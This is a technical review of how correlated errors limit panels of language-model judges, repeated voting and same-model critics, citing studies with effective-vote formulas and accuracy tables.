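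Some of these errors are debatable. On the sets with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed. Still, the overlap limited the gain from combining Jev with a judge. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system that kept Jev's confident verdicts and sent the rest to one of these language-model judges. Even when they used the answer key to choose the confidence threshold, the system beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points.

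### Nine judges and two effective votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how correlated errors affect a whole panel of judges. On 1,000 items, nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority opinion of 100 human annotators on each item. Across the 36 pairs of judges, the average correlation between errors was 0.391.

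The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges whose average error would vary as much as the panel's. If one judge's error has variance σ², the average over n independent judges has variance σ²/n. With k judges whose errors have an average correlation r, the variance is

σ²(1 + (k − 1)r)/k.

Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

For this panel, n = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Five judges with the same correlation would provide 1.95, and no number of them could provide more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

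Kohli also estimated how accurate a vote would have been if the judges had made the same kinds of errors independently. The table includes two other similar datasets and RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two replies.

| Dataset | Estimate for independent judges | Vote of nine judges | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main test) | 94.0% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 91.7% | 77.7% | 84.2% |
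| AlphaNLI | 96.3% | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 99.5% | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On the main test, all nine judges gave the same label to 319 items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. Independent judges would almost never all agree on a wrong label. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy hardly helped.

The comparison with the best judge slightly understates the panel's benefit, because finding that judge requires an answer key. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on the main test, so using all nine instead of one picked at random would have raised the score by 4.5 points on average.

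The estimates for independent judges may also be too high. Kohli adjusted them for difficulty by grouping items by how much the human annotators disagreed. But an item can be easy for people and hard for models, and a vote does badly on items that most judges get wrong, even if their remaining errors are independent. Some of the 22-point shortfall on the main test could therefore come from differences in difficulty that the grouping missed, though that would not make the panel any more accurate.

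### Pairing different model families

Combining models from different developers did little to reduce the correlation in Kohli's panel. Pairs from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers.

Gorbett and colleagues tested the idea by having 15 open-weight models from five families judge whether claims were true. They compared the families using two types of linear probe instead of the models' written answers. These probes are simple classifiers trained to read a true-or-false verdict from a model's internal activations.

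| Probe | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | Both accept a false claim, same family | Both accept a false claim, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

The formula shows why the lower correlation helped so little. If two checkers each accept 20% of false claims, reducing their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Part of that small gain was lost because two of the five families contributed only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average. Without those two models, mixing families reduced shared false acceptances by about one percentage point with the first probe and not at all with the second.

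Individual pairs varied much more, from 0.5% to 29% across models and datasets. Measuring a pair on labelled examples is therefore a better way to choose a second checker than looking at who made it. These results may not carry over exactly to judges that write out their reasoning. Errors might also overlap more on a generator's own answers than on the claims tested, which came from fixed datasets.

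### A check that needs no answer key

Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to detect some shared errors without labels. They give both checkers two claims, exactly one of which is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72", and ask about each claim separately. A checker that accepts both must be wrong about one. If both checkers accept both claims, they share an error, which can be counted without knowing which claim is false.

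Suppose two checkers judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim, and the check finds these errors. In the other four, both reject the true claim. Their verdicts are then consistent, so without an answer key these cases look exactly like correct agreement. The check therefore gives a minimum number of shared errors but doesn't show how many more there are.

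How many shared false acceptances the check finds depends on the checkers. With the models' direct yes-or-no answers, it found 71% to 98% of them, depending on the dataset, largely because the models said "yes" too often. After the researchers corrected for that tendency, it found 30% to 78%. With probes trained on both claims of each pair, it found 5% to 77%. A checker trained to be consistent contradicts itself less often, so the check misses more of its errors.

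The same idea could work on a candidate pool. When a question has only one right answer, two candidates with different answers cannot both be correct. If a judge and a critic each approve both candidates in separate calls, they have both approved at least one wrong answer. But this check cannot detect a shared error when both approve the same popular wrong answer and reject everything else.

### Agreement among models that solve the question

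In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) reports a much better result for combining models. Qwen3-235B wrote twelve candidates for each question. Three models from other developers (DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) then each solved the question once without seeing the candidates. The system selected the candidate whose answer matched the most solutions. In another method, Qwen scored each of its own candidates once from 0 to 10.

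| Selector | AIME 2024 (30 questions) | MATH (500) | OlympiadBench (674) | GPQA (198) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over the pool | 36.7% | 95.2% | 65.4% | 33.3% |
| Qwen's own scores | 30.0% | 93.2% | 62.2% | 26.3% |
| Agreement with other models | 56.7% | 96.6% | 72.6% | 35.9% |
| Oracle ceiling | 56.7% | 98.6% | 79.1% | 53.0% |

On OlympiadBench, agreement recovered just over half of the vote's selection gap. The lead over the vote on GPQA could be due to chance.

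This appears to contradict Kohli's result, and lower correlation does not explain the difference. In Liu's experiments, errors by models from different families had an average correlation of 0.47, higher than the 0.391 among the nine judges. Under the formula for effective votes, four such models count as only about 1.7 votes.

Models that fail together are more likely to give the same wrong answer when there are few wrong answers to choose from. In Kohli's main test each item had only two wrong labels, so judges that failed together often chose the same one. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, and on 29 of those they all gave the same wrong label. A mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, and models that fail on it usually give different ones, so two matching correct answers can win a vote. When Liu had all four models answer directly, they never all gave the same wrong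 answer to an AIME problem, and they did so on only 0.4% of MATH problems. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, they all gave the same wrong answer on 14.3% of questions, and about 30% of their unanimous answers were wrong.

The two studies also use different baselines. Kohli compared the panel with its best member, while Liu compared agreement with methods that used only the generator. Liu acknowledges that a panel's vote does not beat its strongest member when the members differ greatly in ability. The findings are therefore compatible. Agreement between solvers can be good evidence on open-ended questions, even though a panel of judges choosing among a few labels does little better than its best member.

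Some of Liu's gain probably came from bringing in stronger models. On AIME 2024, a vote over twelve of DeepSeek's answers scored 63.3%, compared with 36.7% for Qwen's. Using the other models' answers to choose from Qwen's pool scored 56.7%, but the four models' direct vote scored 70.0%, so anyone with access to all four could have done better with the direct vote.

To separate the effect of independence from that of ability, Liu compared votes among different models with the average result when each of those models voted repeatedly on its own. Mixing models gained 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME 2024, or only about four or five questions. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, the difference was between −0.8 and +3.6 points.

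The judge was also weak because it gave each candidate a single whole-number score, which often produces ties. Liu concedes that pairwise comparisons or a better prompt could narrow the gap. The experiment shows only that agreement among several models beat one simple form of self-judging.

The science results warrant particular caution because the four models together scored only 46% on MMLU-Pro, while DeepSeek reports more than 82% for its newer V4 models. Liu also found that two of the six unanimous "errors" on GPQA were correct answers that the grader had rejected for their wording. Wording should not matter if models are choosing an option letter, so the grading may have lowered all the science scores.

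### Repeating the same judge

Asking one judge several times removes only the errors that change from call to call. Suppose two judges are each wrong 20% of the time. The first has a 20% chance of error on every item. The second is always wrong on one item in ten, and on the rest it has an 11% chance of error. A majority vote over repeated calls gives these error rates:

| Votes per item | All errors random | Half the errors consistent |
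|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10% | 13% |
| 5 | 6% | 11% |
| 9 | 2% | 10% |
| Without limit | 0% | 10% |

Real judges make some of their mistakes consistently, so voting over repeated judgments helps only up to a point. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 2,458 items, each asking a judge whether a research report or a coding agent's log meets one stated requirement. They had six models judge a fifth of the items repeatedly. Voting improved accuracy, more so on the long coding logs, but most of the gain came within three to five votes. The mistakes that remained were ones the judge made consistently.

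Different judges could correct more of each other's errors here than in Kohli's panel. For GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, the average overlap between two judges' errors was 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding logs. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict on the coding logs, treating optional conditions as requirements, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps.

Two judges' errors can overlap little and still be correlated. If overlap means the number of items both judges got wrong divided by the number at least one got wrong, independent judges with error rates of about 7% would overlap by only about 4%. An overlap of 16% corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.2 between their errors. The second judge would still be right on about 70% of the first one's errors, but when the two disagree, another method is needed to decide which is right. Peng and colleagues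 did not test a vote among different judges.

### When the critic is the same model

If a critic is the same model as the judge or generator with a different prompt, its verdict is more like a repeated vote from that model than a vote from a second one. Liu found an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors in repeated answers from one model, compared with 0.52 for models in the same family and 0.47 for models from different families. If a judge and a critic each accepted 20% of wrong answers and their errors had a correlation of 0.68, both would accept about 15% of wrong answers, so the critic would catch only about a quarter of those the judge accepted. With a correlation of 0.47, it would catch about two-fifths.

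These figures may understate how well a critic can do, because they come from a model solving the same problem repeatedly with the same instructions. Searching for a fault is a different task, which can lead a model to examine a case it would otherwise skip. When Elasky and colleagues used Qwen3.5-122B as both critic and judge, adding the critique raised the judge's score by 4.6 points.

Changing only the prompt's wording is less promising. When Kohli rephrased the instructions or reversed the order of the labels for all nine judges, the effective number of votes stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. When the judges reasoned step by step, it fell to 1.94. This experiment measured overlap between models, not between two prompts to one model, but it provides no evidence that rewording or step-by-step reasoning makes errors more independent.

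A model can also be unreliable when it agrees with itself under two prompts. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to produce something with a stated property and then asked each model whether its result had that property. In one test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then answered the new question. Models often failed to choose "none of the above", which shows that a second call can contradict the first even when the model wrote the question.

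A more consistent model is not necessarily a better checker. In a separate test on medical cases, models with higher consistency also repeated more of the mistakes that physicians had confirmed, even after the researchers accounted for benchmark scores. This association across ten models doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes, but it does mean that a critic may approve its own model's answer because the model consistently misunderstands the question.

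A developer can measure how often a critic shares the judge's errors by collecting answers known to be wrong, finding those the judge accepts, and counting how many of them the critic rejects. The same test on correct answers shows how often the critic wrongly rejects them. If a critic built on the same model as the judge misses most of the judge's errors, asking it again will help little, and a different model or a tool check is more likely to supply evidence that the judge lacks.
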